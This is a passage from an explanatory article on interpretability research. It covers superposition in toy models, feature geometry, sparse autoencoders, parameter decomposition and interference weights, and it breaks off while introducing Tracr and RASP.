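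The first sum is the loss from failing to represent features, and the second is the loss from interference. Suppose two features of importance 1 have to fit in one dimension. Storing only the first, with $W = [1, 0]$, gives a loss of 1. Storing both in opposite directions, with $W = [1, -1]$, reduces the first sum to 0 but raises the second to 2. Elhage and colleagues note that a linear network never gains from representing more features than it has dimensions.

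To see what changes with the ReLU, they grouped the inputs by the number of active features. When features are very sparse, nearly all the non-zero inputs have exactly one. If that feature has the value 1, the loss is

$$\sum_i I_i\,\big(1 - \text{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2 + b_i)\big)^2 \; + \; \sum_{i \ne j} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2$$

The interference term is now zero whenever $W_j \cdot W_i + b_j$ is negative. Two features can therefore point in opposite directions without interfering, as long as they aren't active together. A negative bias can also remove the interference from a small positive overlap, though it lowers the outputs of active features too.

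### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, which can be solved by hand, has two equally important features, one hidden dimension, and fixed weights $W = [1, -1]$ with no bias. The hidden value is $x_1 - x_2$, so a positive value is read as the first feature and a negative value as the second.

| Input | Hidden value | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) | 0 |
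| (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | (0, 0.5) | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | (0.3, 0) | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.5 |

The network makes an error only when both features are active, which has probability $p^2$. Each output is then wrong by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two uniform random numbers averages

$$\int_0^1 t^2 \cdot 2(1-t)\,dt = \frac{1}{6}$$

With two outputs, the expected loss is $p^2 \times 2 \times \tfrac{1}{6} = p^2/3$.

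The alternative is to store the first feature perfectly and always guess the second one's mean, $p/2$, using the bias. The loss is then the variance of the second feature, $p/3 - p^2/4$. Sharing the dimension is better when

$$\frac{p^2}{3} < \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}, \quad \text{that is, when } p < \frac{4}{7}$$

At $p = 0.1$, sharing gives a loss of 0.003 and storing only one feature gives a loss of 0.031, about nine times as much. At $p = 0.8$, sharing gives the larger loss, 0.21 compared with 0.11. This happens because the loss from dropping a feature is roughly proportional to $p$, whereas the loss from sharing is proportional to $p^2$.

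The value 4/7 depends on the details of the setup. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the same weights with features that are either 0 or 1. In that case, when $p$ is below 1/2, sharing the dimension is better than storing one feature and always outputting zero for the other. The survey also reports that at $p = 0.05$, a ReLU recovers about 95% of each feature's variance from the shared dimension, while the best linear readout recovers only 50% and does not improve as the features become sparser. A poor score from a linear readout therefore doesn't show that a feature is missing.

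### Phase diagrams

The calculation extends to features of unequal importance. If the second feature has importance $I$, between 0 and 1, sharing costs $(1+I)\,p^2/6$ and dropping that feature costs $I(p/3 - p^2/4)$. The two are equal at

$$p = \frac{4I}{2 + 5I}$$

When the two features are equally important, this again gives 4/7. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, sharing is better only when $p$ is below 0.16, because representing the minor feature can cause errors on the important one.

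Elhage and colleagues mapped these choices in a phase diagram. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the probability $p$ from 1 to 0.01, trained ten networks at each point, discarded the worst, and averaged the rest. The diagram had three regions, in which the network ignored the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored both features in opposite directions. Comparing the losses of the three fixed sets of weights gave a theoretical diagram with a similar layout. Changing $p$ slightly near a boundary can therefore switch the best solution from one arrangement to another. They call this a phase change, meaning only that the change is discontinuous. They found similar regions for three features in two dimensions, where features can share a dimension in two ways. The extra feature can share with one of the others, or it can have its own dimension while the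 other two share.

Training doesn't always produce one of the three fixed choices. Tom McGrath, a DeepMind researcher who commented on the paper, solved the loss exactly for two features in one dimension without a bias. When both features were important and often active, the best solution was to give them nearly the same direction, with both weights close to $1/\sqrt{2}$. Each output is then the average of the two inputs, and the loss is $p/3 - p^2/4$. Storing one feature and outputting the other's mean would give the same loss, but a network without a bias would have to output zero instead of the mean, which raises the loss to $p/3$. McGrath also found that the best weights sometimes change smoothly, which explains a blurry patch in the diagram made from trained models.

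The boundaries also depend on the activation function. Redwood Research reproduced the diagrams and found that they looked quite different with other functions, some of which seemed to lead to more sharing.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two hidden dimensions on five features of varying importance, so a learner can draw each feature as an arrow on a page. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and did not represent the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite arrows and dropped the fifth. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five as a pentagon.

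In a regular pentagon of arrows of length 1, each arrow has two neighbours 72° away and two others 144° away. The overlaps are $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ and $\cos 144° \approx -0.81$. If the first feature alone is active with value 1, the outputs before the bias and ReLU are

$$(1,\; 0.31,\; -0.81,\; -0.81,\; 0.31)$$

The ReLU removes both negative numbers, but the two neighbours still have outputs of 0.31 when they should be zero. A negative bias can reduce this error, but the arrows must then be a little longer, with $\|W_i\|^2 = 1 - b$, to keep an active feature's output at 1. Even then, weakly active features come out too small or disappear.

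Even without a bias, a pentagon can have a slightly lower expected error than two opposite pairs. Suppose the five features are equally important, each active with probability $p$, and so sparse that only one is ever active at a time. In a pentagon, an active feature with value $x$ causes a squared error of $2 \times (0.31x)^2 \approx 0.19x^2$. Since $x^2$ averages 1/3, the total expected error over the five features is about $0.318p$. Two opposite pairs represent four features without error but lose the fifth completely, which gives an expected error of $p/3 \approx 0.333p$.

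Elhage and colleagues tested how stable the pentagon is by starting with five equal features, each active on 5% of inputs, and making one rarer or more common. The other arrows moved away from the feature as it became more common and closer as it became rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution switched abruptly to two pairs of opposite arrows, with that feature left out. By the rough calculation above, which assumes a rigid pentagon with no bias, the switch would happen when the feature was only about 6% rarer. The bias and the freedom to stretch evidently make the pentagon much more stable.

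### Fractions of a dimension

Elhage and colleagues also measured how much of a dimension each feature gets. Their measure, which they call the feature's dimensionality, can be written as

$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^4}{\|W_i\|^4 + \sum_{k \ne i} (W_k \cdot W_i)^2}$$

The numerator is the square of the feature's overlap with itself, and the denominator adds the squares of its overlaps with all the other features. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. In the pentagon,

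$$D_i = \frac{1}{1 + 2(0.31)^2 + 2(0.81)^2} = \frac{1}{2.5} = \frac{2}{5}$$

Five features that each take up 2/5 of a dimension exactly fill the two available dimensions. Lengthening all the feature vectors by the same factor doesn't change the result.

To see which fractions occur in training, Elhage and colleagues used 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, and varied the sparsity. The number of stored features stayed at about two per dimension over a wide range of sparsities, although they had expected it to rise steadily as the features became sparser. Most of the features in that range were in opposite pairs. The geometric reason for this plateau is that $m$ dimensions have room for at most $2m$ directions with no positive overlaps, so opposite pairs are the tightest packing in which a single active feature causes no error.

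At other sparsities, the dimensionalities clustered at a few fractions, each matching a geometric shape.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Overlaps | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 and −0.81 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | some positive, some negative | 3/8 |

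Many of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons confined to a sphere would spread out. This is because, if the stored features all have length 1 and there is no bias, minimising the loss means spreading points over a sphere to reduce interference. For five points, the solution to the physical problem is a triangle with one point above it and one below. In the toy model, these are a triangle and a pair of opposite features perpendicular to its plane. The three features in the triangle each have a dimensionality of 2/3, and the two in the pair each have 1/2. Features in separate shapes don't interfere, which limits how many errors can add up at once.

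A triangle handles any single active feature perfectly because its overlaps are all negative. But Shi and colleagues point out that if all three features are active with the same value, their arrows cancel and the hidden vector is zero, just as when no feature is active. No decoder could distinguish these two inputs, so the arrangement only works if all three features are rarely active together.

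The packing doesn't grow without limit in larger spaces, either. A space with many dimensions has room for a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles, which might suggest that a network could store an exponential number of features. But if each feature is active with a fixed probability, adding features also increases the number active at once. Using a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, Elhage and colleagues derived a limit of the form

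$$n \le C\,\frac{m}{p\,\log(1/p)}$$

where $C$ is a constant. This applies when the network reconstructs its inputs accurately and $W$ satisfies certain conditions. For a fixed $p$, the number of features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, although the limit rises steeply as features become sparser.

The shapes also affect training. In a network that ended with all its features in opposite pairs, the dimensionality of individual features jumped between values during training, and the loss dropped each time. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the smooth loss curves of larger networks might consist of many small jumps like these.

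### Features that occur together

All the results so far assume independent features. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on features that were always active together, as fur, ears and eyes might be in pictures of animals. Where possible, the network placed these features at right angles, because otherwise they would interfere every time they appeared. With two sets of ten such features and ten hidden dimensions, the features within each set were nearly at right angles, and only features from different sets overlapped.

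When there wasn't enough room to give features that occurred together orthogonal directions, the network put them side by side. With even less room, it merged two features into one direction that represented their sum. Features that never appeared together pointed in opposite directions.

In an experiment with three pairs of correlated features in two dimensions, the network represented all six features separately when they were active on less than about 5% of inputs. As the features became more common, the two in each pair merged, one pair at a time, until the network was doing little more than principal component analysis. A direction in a trained network might therefore represent a mixture of two features, which is a problem for anyone trying to recover the original ones.

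### Computing with shared neurons

The individual hidden dimensions of the basic network aren't meaningful neurons. Rotating all the columns of $W$ together leaves $W^\top W$ unchanged, so the network behaves identically and there is no reason for a feature to line up with any one neuron. For the same reason, a neuron that responds to several features isn't proof of superposition. As Shi and colleagues explain, if two features lie along two separate neurons, a 45° rotation makes each neuron respond to both, even though the features are still at right angles and don't interfere.

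Elhage and colleagues wanted to study neurons and to find out whether a network could compute with features in superposition as well as store them. They first added a ReLU to the hidden layer and kept reconstruction as the task, but reconstruction doesn't need that ReLU. When the hidden layer had a bias, the network learned to shift its neurons into the range where the ReLU has no effect.

They therefore changed the task to computing absolute values. Active features could now lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the target was $|x_i|$ for each feature, and the two layers had separate weights:

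$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_1 x), \qquad y = \text{ReLU}(W_2 h + b)$$

The obvious way to compute $|x|$ uses two neurons per feature, because $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. With three features and six neurons, the network learned exactly this method. The main experiment had 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for only 20 features by this method.

When features were active on 30% of inputs or more, every neuron handled a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons also responded to other features. At 1%, some neurons handled one feature and others handled several, and the most important features mostly had their own neurons. At 0.1%, every neuron responded to many features. The network could therefore compute approximate absolute values for more features than it could have handled with separate neurons.

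By reading the weights, Elhage and colleagues found one of the methods it used. Suppose a neuron has input weights 2 and −½ for features $a$ and $b$, and output weights ½ and 2:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(2a - \tfrac{1}{2}b), \qquad \text{contribution to } |a| = \tfrac{1}{2}h, \qquad \text{contribution to } |b| = 2h$$

If $b = -1$ and $a = 0$, the neuron's value is ½. It correctly adds 1 to the output for $b$ and adds an error of only ¼ to the output for $a$. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, its value is 2. It correctly adds 1 to the output for $a$, but it also adds 4 to the output for $b$, which should be zero. In effect, the network concentrates the interference in one place and cancels it with a second neuron, which strongly lowers the output for $b$ whenever $a$ is positive. The final ReLU then turns the negative result into zero.

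The researchers traced this solution in the weights, which is good evidence that training can find it. They didn't explain every weight, though, and they left open whether absolute value is typical of the computations in real networks.

### A link to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that causes a large error. Superposition offers a simple way to make one, because slight changes to several features can add up to a large change in the output for another feature that overlaps with them. Without superposition, the row of $W^\top W$ for the first feature is $(1, 0, 0, \dots)$, and only a change to that feature affects its output. Superposition adds other nonzero entries to the row, so an attacker can also alter the output by changing other features.

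The size of the effect depends on the dimensionality $D_i$. If an attacker can change the input by a vector of length $\epsilon$, they can change output $i$, before the ReLU, by at most $\epsilon$ times the length of row $i$. When $W_i$ has length 1, the square of that row's length is $1/D_i$, so the largest squared change is $\epsilon^2/D_i$. In a pentagon, this is 2.5 times as large as without superposition.

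Elhage and colleagues tested adversarial attacks up to a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability to these attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, closely following the number of features per dimension. They were reluctant to say how much this explains about real networks, since there are good theories of adversarial examples that don't involve superposition.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment to 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions, with a more conventional attack. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a marked dip when the features formed opposite pairs. They also tested the reverse effect by training networks on a mixture of normal and attacked inputs. These networks stored fewer features per dimension, and they were often more robust than their amount of superposition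 would suggest. This result and the dip indicate that robustness depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are.

Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real network is weaker. They compared versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, trained to resist attacks of different strengths. Sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's activations as combinations of a few learned directions, reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions better. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition and couldn't think of another explanation. But nobody can count the features in ResNet18 directly, and Shi and colleagues note that the comparison didn't test other possible causes.

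### What may not carry over to real networks

Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that they had demonstrated superposition only in toy models. They expected it to occur in real networks too, along with the mixture of single-feature and many-feature neurons. They were much less sure that real networks would show the same jumps during training or the same geometry, which they said seemed "too elegant to be true".

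They did point out that some observations fit the toy model. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, later layers have more neurons that respond to several things. These layers detect more specific objects, which are rarer, so the toy model would predict more superposition there. But as Shi and colleagues explain, such neurons can also form in networks with enough dimensions for every feature, for example when several features happen to start out on the same neuron, so counting these neurons can't show how much superposition a network has.

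The toy model also relies on assumptions that may not hold elsewhere. Real features are often correlated, and the experiments with correlated features show that correlation can completely change how the features are arranged. Each toy feature has a single direction, but some concepts in language models seem to need several dimensions or lie along a curve, as the start years did in GPT-2 small.

Knowing the features matters even more, because both $W^\top W$ and the dimensionality formula require a list of features and their directions. A researcher studying a real network has to estimate these first, and a wrong list could make the network look more or less crowded than it is.

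The basic toy network is trained to reproduce its input, whereas a language model is trained to predict text, so it may discard some features and transform others. The importance weights represent this only crudely, because they are fixed in advance and don't depend on what later layers do with a feature. The absolute-value task is closer to real computation, but each output still depends on only one input.

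### Superposition as an exercise

The five-feature network has 15 parameters: ten weights and five biases. It trains quickly on an ordinary computer, and its whole solution fits in one small plot. A learner can first predict the result by algebra, then train the network and check whether the arrows in the plot match the prediction. If they don't, the learner can compute the loss of the predicted arrangement to tell whether the prediction was wrong or training got stuck.

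The main practical difficulty is that training gets stuck. Elhage and colleagues found networks with two hidden dimensions much harder to optimise than those with three, and had to train each network several times and keep the copy with the lowest loss. For some five-neuron networks, they trained 1,000 copies. The failed runs are still useful because plotting their losses shows one curve for pentagons and another for opposite pairs, and the phase change occurs where the curves cross.

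The main results are otherwise easy to reproduce. Elhage and colleagues published notebooks for several of the plots, and researchers at Redwood, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated many of the experiments from a draft of the paper, without using the original code. The two OpenAI researchers reported that this took "very little fuss".

Comparing losses at different sparsities does not show whether superposition helped. Sparser inputs have more zeros and are easier to reconstruct, so the loss falls even if the network does not use superposition. A fair comparison keeps $p$ fixed and changes the arrangement, as in the two-feature calculation. Another way is to penalise large hidden activations by adding $\lambda \sum_k |h_k|$ to the loss. In the toy models this removes superposition, and the rise in reconstruction error shows how much superposition had reduced it.

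## Later uses of the superposition toy model

Elhage and colleagues built their toy model to explain superposition, but researchers soon used it to test interpretability methods as well. Because the researchers had chosen the features, they could check a method's results against them.

Many later tests simplify the setup by having the researcher also pick the features' directions, usually at random, instead of leaving them to training. The researcher then generates artificial activations by adding up a few of these directions at a time.

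### Recovering planted features

The method that researchers test most often in this way is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It takes an activation vector $a$, computes a coefficient $z_k$ for each of its learned directions $d_k$, and tries to rebuild $a$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\, a + b), \qquad \hat a = \sum_k z_k\, d_k, \qquad L = \|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k z_k$$

The loss has a reconstruction error term and an L1 penalty on the coefficients. Each $d_k$ has length 1, because otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by using tiny coefficients and very long directions.

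An SAE usually has more directions than $a$ has dimensions, so many different sets of directions could rebuild $a$ perfectly. The penalty favours the planted ones. Suppose one feature is active with value 1. If the SAE has learned that feature's direction, it needs only one coefficient, equal to 1, and the penalty is $\lambda$. If it has to combine two directions that lie 45° to either side, each needs a coefficient of 0.71, and the penalty rises to $1.41\lambda$. In general, the coefficients of a perfect reconstruction can't add up to less than the length of $a$, and they equal it only if every direction in use points along $a$. The argument is harder when several features are active at once.

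The penalty also makes the coefficients too small, an error called shrinkage. If the true value is 2 and $\lambda = 1$, the SAE minimises $(2-z)^2 + z$, which gives $z = 1.5$.

In Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tested whether SAEs find planted features in practice. They had thought that an SAE might reconstruct the data well using the wrong directions. They planted twice as many random directions as there were dimensions, made some features more common than others, and made some tend to occur together. To score the result, they matched each planted direction $f_i$ with the most similar learned one and averaged the cosine similarities:

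$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_k\, \cos(f_i, d_k)$$

A score of 1 means the SAE found every planted direction. The SAEs recovered the features almost completely when the penalty was roughly 0.03 to 0.3, even with up to eight times as many directions as features. When the penalty was too small, they still reconstructed the data well but recovered the features poorly, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features. One weakness of the score is that it ignores extra directions that match no feature.

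### From planted features to a language model

A researcher working on a language model can't compute this score, so Sharkey, Braun and Millidge looked for signs of success that don't require knowing the true features. On the toy data, an SAE that was too large had units that never activated, the losses stayed flat over the best range of penalties, and SAEs of different sizes agreed on the features. They then trained SAEs on the MLP activations of a small six-layer transformer. Even the largest SAE had no unused units, and SAEs of different sizes often learned different features. Sharkey later suspected that they hadn't trained these SAEs for long enough. He also regretted publishing a tentative estimate of more than 100,000 features in a 256-dimensional model, because many readers had taken it too seriously.

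Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) gave a much more convincing demonstration. The researchers took a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, collected activations from 8 billion data points, and trained SAEs with between 512 and about 131,000 directions. Many of the resulting features were far easier to interpret than the neurons, including features for Hebrew text, DNA sequences and base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. Nobody had built these features into the model, so the researchers had to judge them by the text that activated them and the tokens they made more likely. Those checks are good evidence that the features are meaningful, but they can't show how many features the SAE missed or whether the model computes with the same units. Sharkey thought that SAE features were probably too fine-grained, and that SAEs left a gap between finding features and explaining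 circuits.

### Decomposing the weights

Sharkey and Braun then worked on methods that split up a network's weights instead of its activations. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) and tried it first on the toy model of superposition.

In the pentagon network, which stores five features in two dimensions, $W$ has five columns, one for each feature. When only the third feature is active, setting the other four columns to zero barely changes the network's output. Braun and colleagues therefore wanted APD to split $W$ into five matrices, each containing one of the original columns and zeros elsewhere. Standard methods such as singular value decomposition can't do this, because they produce at most two components for a matrix with two rows.

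APD trains a set of components that must add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input. APD uses gradients to estimate how important each component is for an input, then runs the network with only the highest-ranked ones. The researcher has to guess roughly how many to keep, and the results are very sensitive to that guess.

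*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) removed the need to guess. Its method, SPD, learns an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 for each component on each input, then multiplies the component by a random number between $g$ and 1. The network's output has to stay the same. A component with $g = 0$ might be removed completely, partly or not at all, so $g$ can safely be zero only if the output is the same in every case. A penalty pushes every $g$ as low as possible.

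| Toy model | Method | Cosine similarity to the true columns | Length relative to the true columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |

Both methods found the right directions, but APD's components were 7% to 11% too short, a form of shrinkage. Bushnaq and colleagues also made the task harder by inserting an identity matrix between the two layers. This leaves the network's output unchanged, but a correct decomposition needs two more components to make up the identity matrix. SPD found all seven components for the pentagon network, but APD failed.

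The ground truth here is less certain than for planted features. The researchers know every weight, but they had to argue that single columns are the right pieces to divide the weights into. The argument is convincing for this model but was much less clear for the next one they tried.

### The dispute over compressed computation

Braun and colleagues wanted a network that both stores and computes with more features than it has neurons. They trained a network on 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1 to output $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each input $x_i$. A residual connection carries the inputs straight to the output, so the MLP only has to compute the 100 ReLU functions, but it has just 50 neurons. They called this compressed computation because they suspected it might differ from computation in superposition.

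A network that computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest would have an average squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083, per active input. The trained network's error was about 0.06, and it treated all 100 inputs similarly, so it seemed to share neurons among the functions.

APD and SPD both split the MLP's input weights into 100 components, one per function. APD also split the output weights into about 100 components, while SPD produced a single 50-dimensional component for them. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD's result for the output weights was wrong because of a poorly chosen setting, but they acknowledge that they hadn't known beforehand which result to expect. Before SPD, APD's result had counted as a success.

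There was also a problem with the network itself. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues (2025), a group that included Heimersheim, who had also worked on APD, traced the low error to the residual connection. The network represents its inputs as random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. Two such directions typically overlap by about 0.03, so the residual connection delivers each input mixed with a little of the others. In effect, the MLP's target is

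$$\text{ReLU}(x_i) + \sum_j M_{ij}\, x_j$$

where the matrix $M$ cancels the unwanted mixing. The MLP can lower its error by correcting the mixture, and it doesn't need to compute any extra ReLU functions to do so.

Bhagat and colleagues tested this by changing $M$. The network's advantage over the simple 50-function solution grew with the size of the matrix, up to a point, and disappeared when they removed the matrix. To rule out that the mixing merely helped training, they took a network trained with the mixing and continued training it without. Its error immediately rose to at least that of the simple solution. This is strong evidence that the original network didn't show computation in superposition. APD and SPD may still have described its weights correctly, but they hadn't passed the test Braun and colleagues intended.

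A later version of the task does seem to make a network share its neurons. The network has no residual connection, and its loss uses the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Suppose a network can either get one function right and miss another by 1, or miss both by 0.75. The squared errors add up to 1 for the first option and 1.13 for the second, which favours getting one right. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.63, which favours sharing. With the fourth-power loss, the network computed all 100 functions about equally well, using five to seven neurons for each input, in groups that overlapped. Researchers could reproduce most of its performance from a short description of those groups, so parameter decomposition can now be tested on a better-understood network.

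In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) tried a different task, in which a network with a limited number of neurons has to compute the logical AND of every pair of inputs. With 100 inputs, using one neuron per pair would take 4,950 neurons. Theorists had already designed circuits that could do such tasks with fewer neurons, and Newgas wanted to know whether training would produce them.

### Interference weights

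Superposition also makes the connections between features harder to read, even after a researcher has found the right features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) showed this in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* by reexamining the original toy model. The network's task is to copy each feature from input to output, so the ideal connections form an identity matrix, with a 1 from each feature to itself and zeros everywhere else. The actual connections are the entries of $W^\top W$. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, 9,900 of the 10,000 entries should be zero, but many aren't, because the features' directions overlap. These unwanted entries, called interference weights, affect the output without helping the network do its task.

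When Olah and colleagues retrained the network from a different random start, the useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. *Towards Monosemanticity* had found a very similar pattern in the weights from SAE features to output tokens, which suggests that real models have interference weights too.

In this toy model, a researcher could remove most of the interference by ignoring small weights. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, however, some of the apparent interference was as large as the useful weights. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated set of ideal connections. The most direct way to separate interference from useful weights is to delete each weight in turn and see whether the loss rises. But a model with 10 million features has 100 trillion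 possible connections, far too many to test. Estimates that need less computation, such as a weight's average contribution, looked promising on the toy model. Olah and colleagues asked readers to treat all of this as preliminary. The problem of interference was also their main reason for developing attribution graphs, which trace a model's behaviour on one prompt at a time. Goodfire made one of these graphs for the greater-than task.

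Their note also raises a difficulty for parameter decomposition. Suppose a network has to double each of two features that point in opposite directions along one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both. If each feature had its own component with a weight of 2, the components would sum to 4 instead of the network's actual weight of 2. Olah and colleagues suspect that overlapping circuits sometimes combine more like a maximum than a sum. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 successor to SPD that searches for the most damaging ablations instead of choosing them at random. They point out that nobody has tested whether parameter decomposition can separate useful weights from interference in a network where the interference is known.

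### Superposition and scaling laws

Interference might also help explain why larger language models predict text better. Their loss falls roughly as a power of their size, but researchers disagree about the cause. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied this with a toy model of up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others. They varied the number of hidden dimensions, $m$, and controlled the amount of superposition by changing weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks the weights.

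With little superposition, the network stores about $m$ of the most common features and drops the rest. If feature $i$ is active with probability $p_i$, the loss is roughly

$$L \approx \frac{4}{3}\sum_{i > m} p_i$$

where 4/3 is the average squared value of an active feature in their data. If $p_i$ is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha > 1$, the loss is proportional to $1/m^{\alpha - 1}$. For $\alpha = 1.2$, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%. If the frequencies don't follow a power law, the loss doesn't either.

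With strong superposition, the network stores every feature, and the loss comes from their overlaps. The squared overlap between two random directions in $m$ dimensions averages $1/m$, so doubling the width halves the loss. Liu and colleagues found this relationship for a wide range of feature frequency distributions, though not when a few features were far more common than the rest.

They also found strong superposition in four families of open language models, whose losses fell with width at about the predicted rate. The match is impressive for such a simple model, but it doesn't show that overlap causes the drop in loss in real models. The toy model has no transformer layers, and widening a language model also increases what its layers can compute.

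### Does success on toy data carry over?

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge's nearly perfect recovery depended heavily on the data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) put 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, or 32 per dimension instead of two, with an average of 20 active at a time. They tested four newer kinds of SAE, each configured with the correct numbers of total and active features.

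When all the features were equally common, TopK, a design that keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients for each input, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none. BatchTopK, for example, found only 3 of the 3,200, although its reconstructions explained about two-thirds of the variance in the data. When some features were much rarer than others, as they probably are in language, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. TopK's near-perfect score was therefore a poor guide to its performance on even slightly more realistic toy data.

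Korznikov and colleagues then used two real language models to compare ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose directions or activation patterns they kept at or near random values. The restricted SAEs did about as well on standard tests, scoring 0.87 against the ordinary SAEs' 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's knowledge. The ordinary SAEs may still have learned something useful that these tests could barely detect.

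Toy data can also be used to check the benchmarks that evaluate SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six scores from SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests for language models. Two of them could get worse as an SAE trained. On synthetic data, where Chanin knew which SAEs were better, one of these two sometimes ranked them in nearly the reverse order. Chanin couldn't check every score this way. For example, one score relies on a language model's description of what activates each feature, but synthetic features have no meaning to describe.

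Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, tried to make the data more realistic. They planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies, so that a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is. The best SAEs scored about 0.88 on F1, which penalizes both missed features and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Logistic regression, a simple classifier trained with the correct labels, scored 0.974, so the activations contained information that the SAEs didn't fully separate. Other researchers had found that logistic regression also outperforms SAEs on real language models.

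Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that success on their data wouldn't guarantee success on a language model, but they argue that failure is informative. SAEs assume that features are sparse and have fixed directions, and both are true of the synthetic data by construction. If an SAE fails on this data, it is unlikely to work on a real model, where the assumptions may be false. This is a good answer to anyone who attributes SAEs' poor results on language models entirely to features that don't have fixed directions.

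The argument only works if the toy data is easier than a real model in every way that matters, and that isn't certain. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their SAEs 4,096 directions for 16,384 features, which makes some mixing of features hard to avoid. They argue that SAEs for language models are probably too small as well, but nobody knows by how much. Their planted directions are also close to random, whereas Elhage and colleagues' trained networks placed features that occurred together at right angles when there was room. A method that used this arrangement could fail on random directions and still work on a trained network. Researchers could check this by training a larger version of the original toy model on the same correlated features and running the SAEs on the directions it learns.

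## Transformers compiled from programs with Tracr

When researchers explain how a trained network works, they have no known correct explanation to check theirs against. The docstring circuit, for example, passes some tests and fails others, and researchers can't look up which connections the model really uses. With Tracr, a researcher writes a program and compiles it into the weights of a transformer that runs it, so the correct explanation is known before the model exists. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr at Google DeepMind to supply such models. In *Tracr*, they compared ordinary interpretability research to inventing a microscope lens without ever being able to point it at a familiar shape.

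### Programming with attention

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a language that *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced to express what a transformer can compute. Every RASP variable is a sequence as long as the input. The two built-in variables are `tokens` and `indices`, which for the input "hello" are [h, e, l, l, o] and [0, 1, 2, 3, 4]. Programs make new sequences from these in two ways.

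Elementwise operations work on each position separately, as an MLP layer does. For example, `indices + 1` gives [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], and `tokens == "l"` is true at the third and fourth positions.

To move information between positions, a program uses `select` and `aggregate`, which together correspond to an attention head. `select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a condition, and checks the condition for every pair. `aggregate` then averages another sequence over the positions that each query selected. With keys [0, 1, 2], queries [1, 2, 3] and the condition that the key is smaller than the query, averaging the values [10, 20, 30] gives

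$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \; [10, 20, 30] \;\longrightarrow\; [10, 15, 20]$$

Each row of the matrix belongs to one query. The second query selects the first two keys, so its result is the average of 10 and 20.

Because attention can only average, even finding the length of the input takes some thought. The standard solution makes a sequence that is 1 at the first position and 0 everywhere else, then averages it over all positions. On "hey" this gives 1/3, and an elementwise operation turns 1/3 into 3. With the length available, reversing a string takes two lines:

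```
flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
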